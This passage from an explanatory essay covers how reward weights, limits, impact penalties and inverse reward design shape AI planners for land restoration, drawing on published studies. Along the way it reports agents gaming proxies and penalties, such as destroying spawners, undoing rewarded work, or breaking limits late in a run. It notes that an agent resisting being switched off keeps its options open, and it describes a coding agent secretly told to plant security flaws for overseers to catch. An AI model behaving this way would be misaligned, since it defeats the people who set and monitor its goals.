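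### The judgements inside a weight

Choosing a weight is a value judgement about how much of one good people should give up for another. In CAPTAIN's biodiversity score, the weights for the five levels of extinction risk are 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Bringing 30 per cent of a critically endangered species' population into restored cells therefore scores 64 times as much as doing the same for a common one. Many conservationists would agree that the endangered species should count for more, but few could say why the ratio should be 64 rather than 20.

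The meaning of a weight depends on the scale used to measure each good. Silvestro and colleagues calculate the budget score by dividing the cost by a reference budget, which they describe as arbitrarily large, and subtracting the result from 1. Doubling the reference budget would halve the effect of cost on the plan, even if its weight stayed at 0.5. Similarly, "equal weights" for carbon and biodiversity are equal only on the scales the researchers chose, so a community voting for them would need to see those scales to understand what it was agreeing to.

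An added objective can also be a faulty proxy. CAPTAIN scores the share of a species' population that lives inside restored cells, and this share also rises if the plants outside those cells die. The planner cannot exploit the flaw, because its only action is to restore land. If a later version could also issue logging permits, it could raise its biodiversity score by letting people clear the unrestored cells.

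People can argue about a price per species more easily than about whether b should be 0.1 or 0.25, so designers can convert the exchange rate into a price. Silvestro and colleagues imagined a biodiversity credit for each species that restoration moves out of the threatened categories. They calculated what the credit would have to be worth for a mixed plan to earn as much as the carbon-only plan. It was 0.8 of a carbon credit for the planner with a small weight on biodiversity, and between 2.6 and 3.5 carbon credits for the other three. The simulation's units are arbitrary, so these figures do not translate into dollars.

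Chapman and colleagues attribute power to whoever sets a reward, and that power extends to setting the reward's weights. A useful safeguard is to show people the plans that result from a range of weights, as the Atlantic Forest study does, before anyone chooses one.

### When the system does not follow the weights

Giving a goal a weight can affect a plan only if the system learns how to serve that goal. In *BoreaRL*, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated northern forest to test this. The forest grows near permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year and holds a great deal of carbon.

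The goals of storing carbon and keeping the ground frozen conflict in complicated ways. Dense conifers take up carbon well, but their dark crowns absorb heat in summer. They also catch snow before it reaches the ground, which lets the winter cold into the soil. Deciduous trees reflect more sunlight, but they let deep snow build up, which insulates the soil from the cold.

A reinforcement learning agent manages the forest for 50 years. Each year it can add or remove up to 100 trees per hectare and choose a target share of conifers. The simulator then calculates the flows of heat, water and carbon for every half-hour of the year, and includes random fires and insect outbreaks. The carbon reward, which the simulator keeps between −1 and 1, is

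carbon reward = ΔC ÷ 2 − penalties

where ΔC is the carbon gained that year in kilograms per square metre. The agent incurs penalties if living plants hold more than 15 kilograms of carbon per square metre, if the soil holds more than 20, or if the forest reaches 2,000 trees per hectare. It also pays for pointless actions such as thinning an empty stand. Even the carbon goal therefore needed patches, since an agent rewarded only for ΔC would have had a reason to pack in more trees and carbon than a real forest could hold.

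A penalty works only if it is large enough. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 in the year it adds an extra kilogram of carbon to living plants. If this takes the forest over the limit, the penalty is only about 0.033 a year, so breaking the limit increases the agent's total reward whenever fewer than about 15 years remain. The penalty for too many trees is 1, enough to cancel the best possible reward for that year. The formula also contains bonuses for the total carbon stock and for carbon in wood products, but Dsouza and colleagues multiply both by zero.

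The reward for protecting permafrost is

permafrost reward = (cooling − 2.5 × warming) ÷ 40

where cooling and warming are the year's heat flows out of and into the frozen ground, in megajoules per square metre. Warming counts 2.5 times as much because thaw is often irreversible. When the researchers weighted the two equally, the agent accepted about 5 megajoules of warming. With the factor of 2.5, it accepted about 0.1.

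Agents trained for carbon alone learned quickly. They raised the forest's density to about 1,280 trees per hectare and hardly changed the share of conifers. Agents trained only to protect permafrost kept about 1,000 trees per hectare, but they barely improved with practice, so the lower density may simply reflect how little they had learned.

The dense conifer forests came from an agent that was meant to serve both goals. It used a standard training method and received the relative weight of carbon and permafrost as an input, so that a manager could adjust the balance later. In tests, it mostly chose forests with 75 to 95 per cent conifers. With all the weight on permafrost, it scored 8.8 for carbon and −0.2 for permafrost. With all the weight on carbon, it scored 7.1 and −1.5, so it stored more carbon when carbon had no weight. Scores varied widely between tests, so the difference may be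 chance, but either way the weights did not let a manager adjust the balance as intended.

Dsouza and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agent learns from. Trees add carbon steadily, so the agent is soon rewarded for an action that helps. The effect on permafrost depends on snow, shade and soil over several seasons, so it appears late and is mixed with the effects of random weather. During training, the carbon signal overwhelmed the weaker permafrost signal. Biodiversity may pose the same difficulty outside a simulation, because rare species recover slowly and surveyors miss many of them. CAPTAIN avoided most of this difficulty by counting every simulated plant at every step.

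A third agent did much better by skipping some of the practice sites. Its average combined score was 8.5, compared with 4.7 for the standard agent and 4.3 for a simple rule with a target of 1,000 trees per hectare. As the weight on carbon increased from 0 to 1, its carbon score rose from 2.5 to 10, while its permafrost score stayed between 7.3 and 8.1. It favoured moderate densities and a mixture of species, which protected the frozen ground with little loss of carbon. However, it mostly skipped the more southerly sites, where the soil was at greater risk of warming, so it had less practice where permafrost most needed protection.

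BoreaRL is a test for learning methods, and its developers say managers should not use it for decisions without calibrating it against field data. It still gives managers a reason to check that a planner responds to its weights. There is no point in negotiating the weight on permafrost if doubling it does not change the forest.

### Behaviour near a limit

With a limit, people don't have to decide how much carbon a species is worth, but they still have to decide where to set the limit. An optimiser will usually go right up to it. The district's plan with a floor of 500 points scores exactly 500, so if the biodiversity estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the true score will be below the floor about half the time. Adding a safety margin of 50 points would mean giving up 250 tonnes of carbon a year. A floor of 500 would also allow a large decline in biodiversity from today's score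 of 690.

Some researchers have built rewards around planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on changes to the Earth, such as the build-up of carbon in the air. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained agents in a very simple model of the planet that tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each agent can make renewable energy more competitive through taxes and subsidies, slow economic growth, do both or neither. It must keep excess carbon below 345 billion tonnes and economic output above $40 trillion a year.

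The researchers tried two rewards. A "survival" reward gave the agent 1 point for every step inside the limits and nothing for steps outside them. The other reward grew with the distance from the limits. Agents with the distance reward always reached a region where renewable energy had taken over and the world stayed within the limits without further management.

Some agents with the survival reward also reached this region. Others settled close to the limits in a fossil-fuel economy and could never reach the safe region. They stayed inside the limits only by intervening repeatedly. The survival reward gives both futures the same score, although a government that stopped acting for a few years would cross the limits only in the second.

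The distance reward also has weights. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Nardelli and colleagues, 2023), a later test on the same model, measured the straight-line distance from the point where the limits meet. On this measure, high economic output can make up for being close to the carbon limit. The reward also keeps rising as the economy grows, so it builds in the political position that endless growth is desirable, which the word "boundary" does not suggest.

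Wolf and colleagues also raised the carbon limit from 345 to 600 billion tonnes, so many futures that count as safe in their version would have counted as failures in the earlier one. Their agents still seemed bound to fail from some starting points. The economy outgrew the supply of renewable energy, burned more fossil fuel and crossed the limit. The researchers suspect that no policy could have avoided this, but they have not established it.

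Limits that seem reasonable separately can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the district's funder requires 8,500 tonnes of carbon a year and a conservation agency requires 500 biodiversity points. No plan can satisfy both, because the district can gain at most 8,000 tonnes at 500 points. Software that treats the limits as absolute will report that there is no solution, and the funder and the agency will have to negotiate. A reinforcement learning system that is only penalised for breaking a limit will produce a plan anyway, and will break whichever limit carries the smaller penalty. Unless somebody checks, the size of the penalties will decide which requirement is missed, and neither organisation will know that the two conflicted.

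A system can also respect a limit throughout a test and break it afterwards. In a more detailed model, Strnad and colleagues found that partly trained agents often took no action between years 20 and 60. The simulated world stayed inside the limits at first, then crossed the carbon limit more than 100 years after the start, so a regulator who tested these agents over 50 years would have seen no violation. With further training, the agents learned to act early.

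### Goods that nobody lists

CAPTAIN's plan for the Atlantic Forest counts farming as a cost, calculated as an average of travel time to the nearest town, elevation and the market value of crops. The budget score favours low-cost land. A family that grows its own food on poor soil far from a market may depend on that land completely, but the market value of its crops is low. In the simulated landscapes, Silvestro and colleagues excluded the most expensive 5 per cent of cells to represent places where restoration might displace people, but this would not protect a village on low-cost land.

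*Strategic approaches to restoring ecosystems can triple conservation gains and halve costs* warns that large restoration commitments could displace food production and impose costs on farmers. Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that planning must include the needs and knowledge of Indigenous and local communities. They suggest restricting the planner to available sites and adding limits set by the land's custodians. Work on including people's feedback in CAPTAIN has begun.

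Longer lists of objectives are becoming common. The research organisation Sustainability in the Digital Age describes an AI-driven study, led by Camilo Alejo, that looks for places in Canada where conservation would bring gains on four ecological dimensions at once, including the protection of threatened species. People who hunt, farm or live on the land would still need to be provided for separately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also still applies to a longer list unless the list is complete.

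Adding an objective can also leave an existing harm in place. With a weight of 6 on biodiversity, the district's plan is much better for wildlife than an all-plantation plan, but it still puts trees on all 700 hectares of grassland. This would probably reduce stream flow and displace the herders.

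## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Weights and limits protect only what someone thought to include. Another remedy is to charge a system for changing the world at all, which gives it a reason to leave streams, herders and seabirds alone even if nobody mentioned them. Such a charge is an impact penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

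reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. The approach assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings largely to suit themselves, so a big change that nobody asked for is more likely to do harm than good.

### A charge for each hectare

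The simplest measure for the 1,000-hectare district is the number of hectares whose land cover differs from the original. Suppose the system loses λ tonnes of its yearly reward for each changed hectare. Planting trees on a hectare of grassland then earns 9 − λ tonnes a year, and replacing a hectare of natural forest with plantation earns 4 − λ.

| Charge per hectare (tonnes a year) | Best plan | Carbon gain (tonnes a year) | Biodiversity points | Grazing land (hectares) |
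|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Plantation everywhere | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Between 4 and 9 | Plant all the grassland, keep the forest | 8,800 | 340 | 0 |
| Above 9 | Change nothing | 2,500 | 690 | 700 |

A penalty of 6 tonnes saves the forest, but only because replacing forest gains less carbon than replacing grassland. If the forest were so old that it had stopped gaining carbon, replacing it would gain 10 tonnes a hectare. A penalty of 9.5 tonnes would then save the pasture, but the system would still fell the forest. The penalty depends on the size of a change and takes no account of its importance.

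Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault in an imaginary chemical factory. Its controller earns reward for production and loses some for every kilogram of waste, so it chooses a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the factory down and a lower one may let it release poison.

Developers often begin with a high λ and lower it until the system does something useful. In the district, the system does nothing when λ is 9.1 tonnes but plants all 700 hectares of grassland when it is 8.9. As with the weights, the change would be less abrupt on real land, but Lindner and colleagues warn that gradual tuning can still take a system straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

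### Relative reachability

A better measure would treat the loss of an old forest as more serious than the loss of a field that people could restore next year. Some earlier methods penalised an agent if it could no longer return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach.

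They first define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the world is already in state y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss over all states s:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

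The "max" means only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach cannot offset one that has become harder to reach.

Suppose one hectare can be grassland, plantation or old forest. People can turn it into grassland or plantation in a year, but old forest takes 200 years to return, and γ is 0.99 a year. Replacing old forest with plantation lowers the reachability of old forest from 1 to 0.13, for an average loss of 0.29 over the three states. Replacing grassland with plantation lowers the reachability of grassland from 1 to 0.99, for an average loss of 0.003. Both plans change one hectare, but replacing old forest now incurs a penalty about 87 times as large.

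The discount factor strongly affects how much reachability the original condition loses. The next table shows the loss under three discount factors, using rough recovery times chosen for illustration.

| Change | Years to recover | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saplings planted on pasture | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Woodland thinned | 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Old forest felled | 200 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 |
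| A metre of peat lost | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A species driven to extinction | Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

With γ at 1, only permanent losses count, so a system could drain a bog without penalty because the peat would return in a thousand years. With γ at 0.9, felling an old forest looks as bad as an extinction. Thawed permafrost belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on whether the climate ever allows the ground to freeze again. Whoever chooses γ decides how long a loss can last before it counts as permanent.

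The formula also gives every state the same weight. If conservationists remove invasive rats from an island, they make every state with rats there harder to reach, and the penalty rises just as it would for the loss of a native bird. Krakovna and colleagues accept that some tasks require irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and rely on a large enough task reward to outweigh the penalty. They also suggest weighting the states according to human feedback, which would bring back some of the value judgements that the penalty was meant to avoid.

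Calculating the penalty exactly is practical only in tiny worlds, because it requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other. Even if a state records only the number of whole hectares of each land cover in the district, there are 501,501 possible states and about 250 billion pairs of states. A practical version would use a sample of representative states, and someone would have to make sure that the sample included the ones that matter.

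### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) define side effects in terms of goals rather than states. They expect designers to get the objective wrong at first and correct it later, so the agent should avoid actions that would make the corrected objective impossible to achieve. Since nobody knows what that objective will be, the agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which the designers may even choose at random.

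For each extra goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Dividing by the scale removes the effect of units. Otherwise, expressing the extra goals in kilograms instead of tonnes would make the penalty a thousand times larger.

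Suppose the district's system has three extra goals (raising cattle, growing timber and increasing the number of birds) and could score 100 on each if it did nothing now. Felling the forest would lower the bird score to 40, raise the timber score to 110 and leave the cattle score at 100. The penalty is 60 + 10 = 70, or 0.23 after dividing by the scale of 300. The gain in timber adds to the penalty because the formula counts changes in either direction. Turner and colleagues chose to count both partly because an agent that stops people from switching it off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that.

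Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In each room, an agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The standard agent caused the side effect in three of the rooms. The agent with the full method passed all five tests, and five randomly chosen extra goals were enough for it to pass in the crate room. An agent with relative reachability failed two tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this mainly to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and expect that it would pass if it used their choices for both.

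Random goals can work because many goals share requirements. A broken machine is useless for making anything, and a poisoned river is bad for fishing, irrigation and drinking. The method is weaker when a loss affects few goals. A rare orchid may be irrelevant to almost all of them, so an agent could destroy it with little penalty.

The method also measures what the system could still achieve, which may differ from what people could still achieve. If the system can turn a plantation back into pasture within a year, its ability to raise cattle has hardly changed, even though the herders may have sold their animals and left by then. Relative reachability has the same problem unless the description of the state includes the herders and the penalty gives their loss enough weight.

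### Choosing the baseline

Both methods compare the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can itself create harmful incentives. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. studied three baselines.

| Baseline | What the system compares the world with | What went wrong | An equivalent on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began work | An agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it | Removing every sapling that spreads naturally into a meadow |
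| Inaction | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | An agent earned its reward for saving a vase, then put it back where it would break | Earning a reward for saving a marsh, then draining it |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the system did nothing at this step | A driving agent would pay nothing for spilling coffee if letting go of the wheel would crash the car | Ignoring damage to a riverbank because a flood would otherwise have destroyed it |

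The inaction baseline has the same problem as a carbon credit's baseline, because nobody can observe the world without the project. The stepwise version avoided the first two faults in the experiments. The fault that the table lists for it comes from a thought experiment by Krakovna and colleagues.

Lindner and colleagues point to another weakness of the stepwise version. Suppose an agent opens a door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a restoration crew that cuts a track into a forest should block the track afterwards to keep loggers out, but a system already penalised for the expected logging has no further reason to send anyone to block it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline encourages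 this kind of tidying up while discouraging an agent from undoing its own good work.

### The SafeLife experiments

Gridworlds have few states, and little happens in them unless the agent acts. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a more dynamic test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living square dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. These rules produce patterns that can grow, move or collapse after a small disturbance.

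In SafeLife, an agent walks across the board and creates or removes living squares to earn points. Green patterns earn it nothing, and the test measures how much it disturbs them. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents without any safety incentive. The agents' side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on the task, but did not fall further as the agents became more skilled.

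The researchers then added a penalty for every square that differed from its starting state, much like the charge per hectare. It helped somewhat on static boards, though a high penalty stopped agents from finishing their tasks. On boards with "spawners", which keep producing new life, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners so that nothing new could grow. A land manager with the same objective might remove seed trees to stop a forest from spreading.

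Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The boards have billions of possible states, far too many to give each its own random reward. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The only extra goal was to raise that number. The agent trained for a million steps to pursue this goal, then for 3.9 million on the real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the tasks used a somewhat longer or different schedule. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same basic method without a penalty.

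| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a static board | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns from a static board | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns on a static board with more green squares | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns on a board with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The simple penalty for changed squares reduced side effects more than this on the second and third tasks, but its agents earned less reward, and usually none on the board with spawners. The result on that board is the most relevant to ecosystems, which also change by themselves.

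The experiment was a substantial advance on gridworlds, but the researchers tested agents on the same boards they had trained on, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase with the number of boards. The method did worse than expected with four or eight extra goals, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli could not explain why. The agent stopped moving when λ was high enough. The penalty also does not prevent harmful mistakes during training, so a system would have to learn in a simulation before anyone let it manage land.

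### Adjusting the penalty while the system works

Recent research applies the idea to agents built on language models, where the trade-off between harm and usefulness remains. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents whose favours for one another sometimes damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the share of harmful outcomes in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. By contrast, the findings suggest that automatic reports of the errors an agent's earlier changes caused can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

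Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ change as evidence of harm comes in. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models or simple formulas, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default action. After each decision, λ changes by the rule

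new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is a number from 0 to 1, α is the average rate of harm people will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a decision with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a decision with a harm of 0 lowers it by 0.005, so one fully harmful decision cancels the effect of 19 harmless ones.

Their theorem limits the average harm after t decisions to

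α + [(λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1 + D] ÷ t

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, λ* is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default, and D is the longest delay, in decisions, before harm becomes known. The theorem makes no assumption about how situations follow one another, but it requires the default action to be harmless and the overseers to distinguish every other action from it.

In one test, ten weaker models reviewed patches by a coding agent that the researchers had sometimes secretly told to insert security flaws. Without oversight, 55 per cent of the 300 patches put into use had such a flaw. With a target of 5 per cent, the share fell to 5 per cent, but the agent solved 14.3 per cent of the tasks instead of 29 per cent. In a text game, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 10.9 per cent against a target of 10 per cent.

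The theorem's guarantee is weaker for decisions about land, which are rare and whose harm takes years to appear. Suppose λ* is 1, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the system makes one decision a year. After a century, the guaranteed limit on average harm is 16 per cent, compared with a target of 5 per cent. If harm can take 20 years to appear, the limit is 36 per cent. Starting with a high λ would remove most of this excess, but the system would then begin by choosing the default every year. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls an average.

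### Restoration and decline

An impact penalty discourages restoration because restoring land is meant to change it a great deal. In the earlier example, felling the forest incurred a penalty of 70. Suppose restoring a drained marsh would raise the bird figure from 100 to 160 and lower the cattle figure from 100 to 90. Attainable utility preservation would also give this a penalty of 70. Relative reachability penalises restoration less because it counts only losses, but it gives no credit for habitats the system brings back. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that discovered a free way to absorb carbon dioxide alongside its main task would have a reason not to use it.

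*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further than penalising change. It gives an agent five separate goals in order of priority, with low impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation, ranked above the task itself. In the district, such a strict ranking would prevent both harmful planting and useful restoration, because doing nothing always changes least.

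Doing nothing can also be harmful. A drained bog might lose 2 per cent of its remaining peat every year, so that about half is gone after 35 years. Under either inaction baseline, a system that leaves the drains open incurs no penalty, because the peat would have disappeared anyway. Under the starting-state baseline, it loses reward every year and has a reason to block the drains. That baseline works best here, although it made agents interfere with sushi. Before choosing a baseline, a manager would have to know which changes are natural and which are damage, and a single landscape may contain both.

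One solution is to replace "do nothing" with a routine that experts already know to be safe, such as keeping the pumps running or continuing the herders' customary grazing. Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible. The theorem about adjusting λ would also need such a routine, because leaving the drains open is not a harmless default.

### Slow damage and small steps

To penalise delayed effects, a system has to simulate the future twice, once with its action and once without. A short simulation can miss part of the effect. In the catchment experiments that Bentley and Coomes combined, rivers went on losing water for decades after tree planting. A system that looked only five years ahead would detect about three-fifths of the loss reached by year 25. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences between the two futures over all later steps, giving less weight to more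 distant ones, while Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents compared the two futures at a single later step.

Both simulations usually assume that the system does nothing after its next action. Suppose it pumps a little groundwater each year. In the simulation, the pumping stops after one year and the aquifer refills, so the penalty is small. A year later the system makes the same comparison, starting from a slightly lower water table. After 30 years the wells may be dry, although no single comparison showed a serious loss. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating what the system would go on to do, which would reveal the 30 years of pumping. However, if 30 landowners each run their own system, each simulation would also have to include the other 29 systems.

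### Reversibility as a design rule

A manager can use reversibility to decide which actions need approval, rather than including it in the objective as a penalty. The system could make changes that people can undo within a few years, such as moving a fence or resting a pasture, without asking, but would need approval before felling old forest, draining peat or introducing a species. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar approach, where a high impact score prompts a request for human feedback. An approval rule avoids having to find the right penalty weight λ, and restoration can go ahead once people have approved it.

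The rule depends on knowing what can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how researchers have trained systems to learn reversibility from the order of events. If old forest often becomes farmland in the records but farmland never becomes old forest, the change is probably hard to reverse. Satellite records cover only a few decades, so this method cannot tell a loss that lasts 200 years from a permanent one. It might also treat the natural spread of trees into an abandoned field as irreversible.

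Requiring approval for irreversible steps would not protect people from the harm that reversible ones can do. For example, a family could lose its grazing for three years before the grass returns.

### How close the tests come to ecology

Nobody appears to have tested relative reachability or attainable utility preservation on a model of a real ecosystem. Overman and Bayati come closest, with a grid of 120 squares and eight imaginary species. An agent crosses the grid towards a goal and causes harm whenever it enters a square occupied by any of the species, which multiply in warm seasons and become sparse in cold ones. The researchers compared their adjustable λ with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ of 0.2.

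When both versions caused harm on about 22.5 per cent of steps, the adjustable one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The adjustable version's rate of harm also varied much less between runs. In a pair of 70-step examples, it did 61 units of harm in summer, against 88 for the fixed version, but 55 in winter, against 19. Its total was therefore higher, at 116 units against 107. Overman and Bayati defend the winter result on the grounds that the agent explored far more of the grid when each square held fewer animals to harm.

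The grid tests how well a penalty adapts to the seasons, but it does not test whether a penalty protects something nobody listed, because the designers listed all eight species in the penalty. The grid also has no food web, and the agent cannot damage the species' habitat. A harder test could use the ecological tipping point models on which Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained reinforcement learning systems, with a reward that leaves out whatever the tipping point would destroy.

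Ecologists have their own way of calculating which options remain open. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calculates, for a simple model of a predator and its prey, the set of states from which some pattern of harvesting can stay within chosen limits indefinitely. In *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), the limits are a minimum stock and a minimum catch for each species. If the ecosystem leaves this set, managers will eventually break a limit whatever they do, even if both stocks are still above their minimums. Calculating the set gives earlier warning than checking the stocks each year, but it protects seabirds only if someone includes them in the model and sets a minimum for them.

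## Treating the stated target as incomplete evidence of what people want

An impact penalty discourages all kinds of change, including restoration that people would welcome. Another remedy keeps the target but changes how the system interprets it. An ordinary planner treats "maximise carbon" as the definition of success. The system could instead treat the instruction as evidence of what people wanted for the sites they had in mind when they gave it. If those sites were worn-out pastures, the instruction is good evidence of what people want done with pasture but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

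Russell explains the idea with the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), he says that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want". He imagines a robot that would have checked whether Midas meant to include his food and his relatives.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a calculation. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot is then used in a place with lava. Her reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into it.

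The robot could avoid this by considering where Alice tested her reward. There was no lava there, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour. The robot therefore can't infer from Alice's choice what she thinks of lava, and it has reason to be careful around it.

The formal version is a rule for how probable each stated reward is, given what the designer truly wants:

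P(stated reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the system would perform on the true objective if it followed the stated reward on the sites the designer considered. β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and if it is zero, the stated reward is no evidence of the true objective. The system combines this rule with its earlier beliefs to work out which true objectives are likely. An exact calculation would require predicting the effects of every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

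Suppose a designer with a pasture in mind can choose between a reward for carbon alone and one that also reserves land for herders. A designer who values herding rates the result of the first at 0 and the second at 1, and a designer who doesn't value herding gives the opposite ratings. With β at 2, the designer who values herding would choose carbon alone 12 per cent of the time, and the other would choose it 88 per cent of the time. If the system considers the two designers equally likely and then receives the carbon-only reward, its estimate of the chance that the designer values herding falls from 50 to 12 per cent. Its estimate of the chance that the designer values peat bogs doesn't change, because the pasture has no peat.

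The method is therefore better at protecting things that were absent from the designer's sites than things that were present but overlooked. The herders in the 1,000-hectare district were there from the start, so the system would take the carbon target as a sign that people accept losing the pasture. That conclusion would be fair if the designer had thought through the consequences, but not if the designer never spoke to the herders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a simple pattern of errors and leave systematic bias to later work.

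### A planner for pasture meets a peat bog

Suppose a planner designed for degraded pasture starts work in a district that also has peat. Trees on the peat need drained ground, and drained peat decays and releases carbon. The designer never considered peat, so two objectives fit the carbon target equally well. In this invented example, the probabilities come from the planner's earlier beliefs, and the values are in tonnes of carbon a year compared with leaving the land alone.

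| What the designer may have wanted | Probability | Planting a hectare of pasture | Draining and planting a hectare of peat |
|---|---|---|---|
| More carbon in trees | 80% | +9 | +9 |
| More carbon in trees and soil together | 20% | +9 | −21 |
| Average of the two | | +9 | +3 |
| Worst case | | +9 | −21 |

A planner that maximises the average drains the bog, because 3 is more than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning for a single compromise objective, so the uncertainty has no effect. Their robot instead samples objectives that fit the evidence and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. A planner that did this would plant the pasture, where the objectives agree, and leave the bog alone. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little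 between the likely objectives.

The planner's caution depends partly on the sample size. If there is a 12 per cent chance that people value herding, a single draw will probably miss it, but there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of ten draws will include it. The sample size could therefore determine whether the herders keep their land, even though nobody thought of it as a decision about them.

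Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grids. The practice grid was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test grid was lava. Robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings during practice but conflicting readings for lava, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors could detect. A carbon planner could similarly favour plots where a satellite map and a field survey both show carbon.

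Inverse reward design also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the software was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to work out what was uncertain from the categories instead of the raw measurements. Land-cover maps also replace measurements with categories. If a map has no category for peat, it may show a bog as pasture, and the planner will have no reason to be cautious there.

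A cautious system can also miss good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The pasture planner might similarly refuse to block the drains in a damaged bog because its designer never considered doing so. The possibilities the system considers must also include the true objective, or something close to it, so someone still has to think of soil carbon.

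The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. But a question helps only if the designer can answer it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. Someone who doesn't know that drained peat releases carbon might approve draining a peatland.

### Learning from people during the work

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an ongoing interaction between a person and a robot as a game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot those preferences and the robot a reason to learn them. For example, if the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, without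 coming to want coffee itself.

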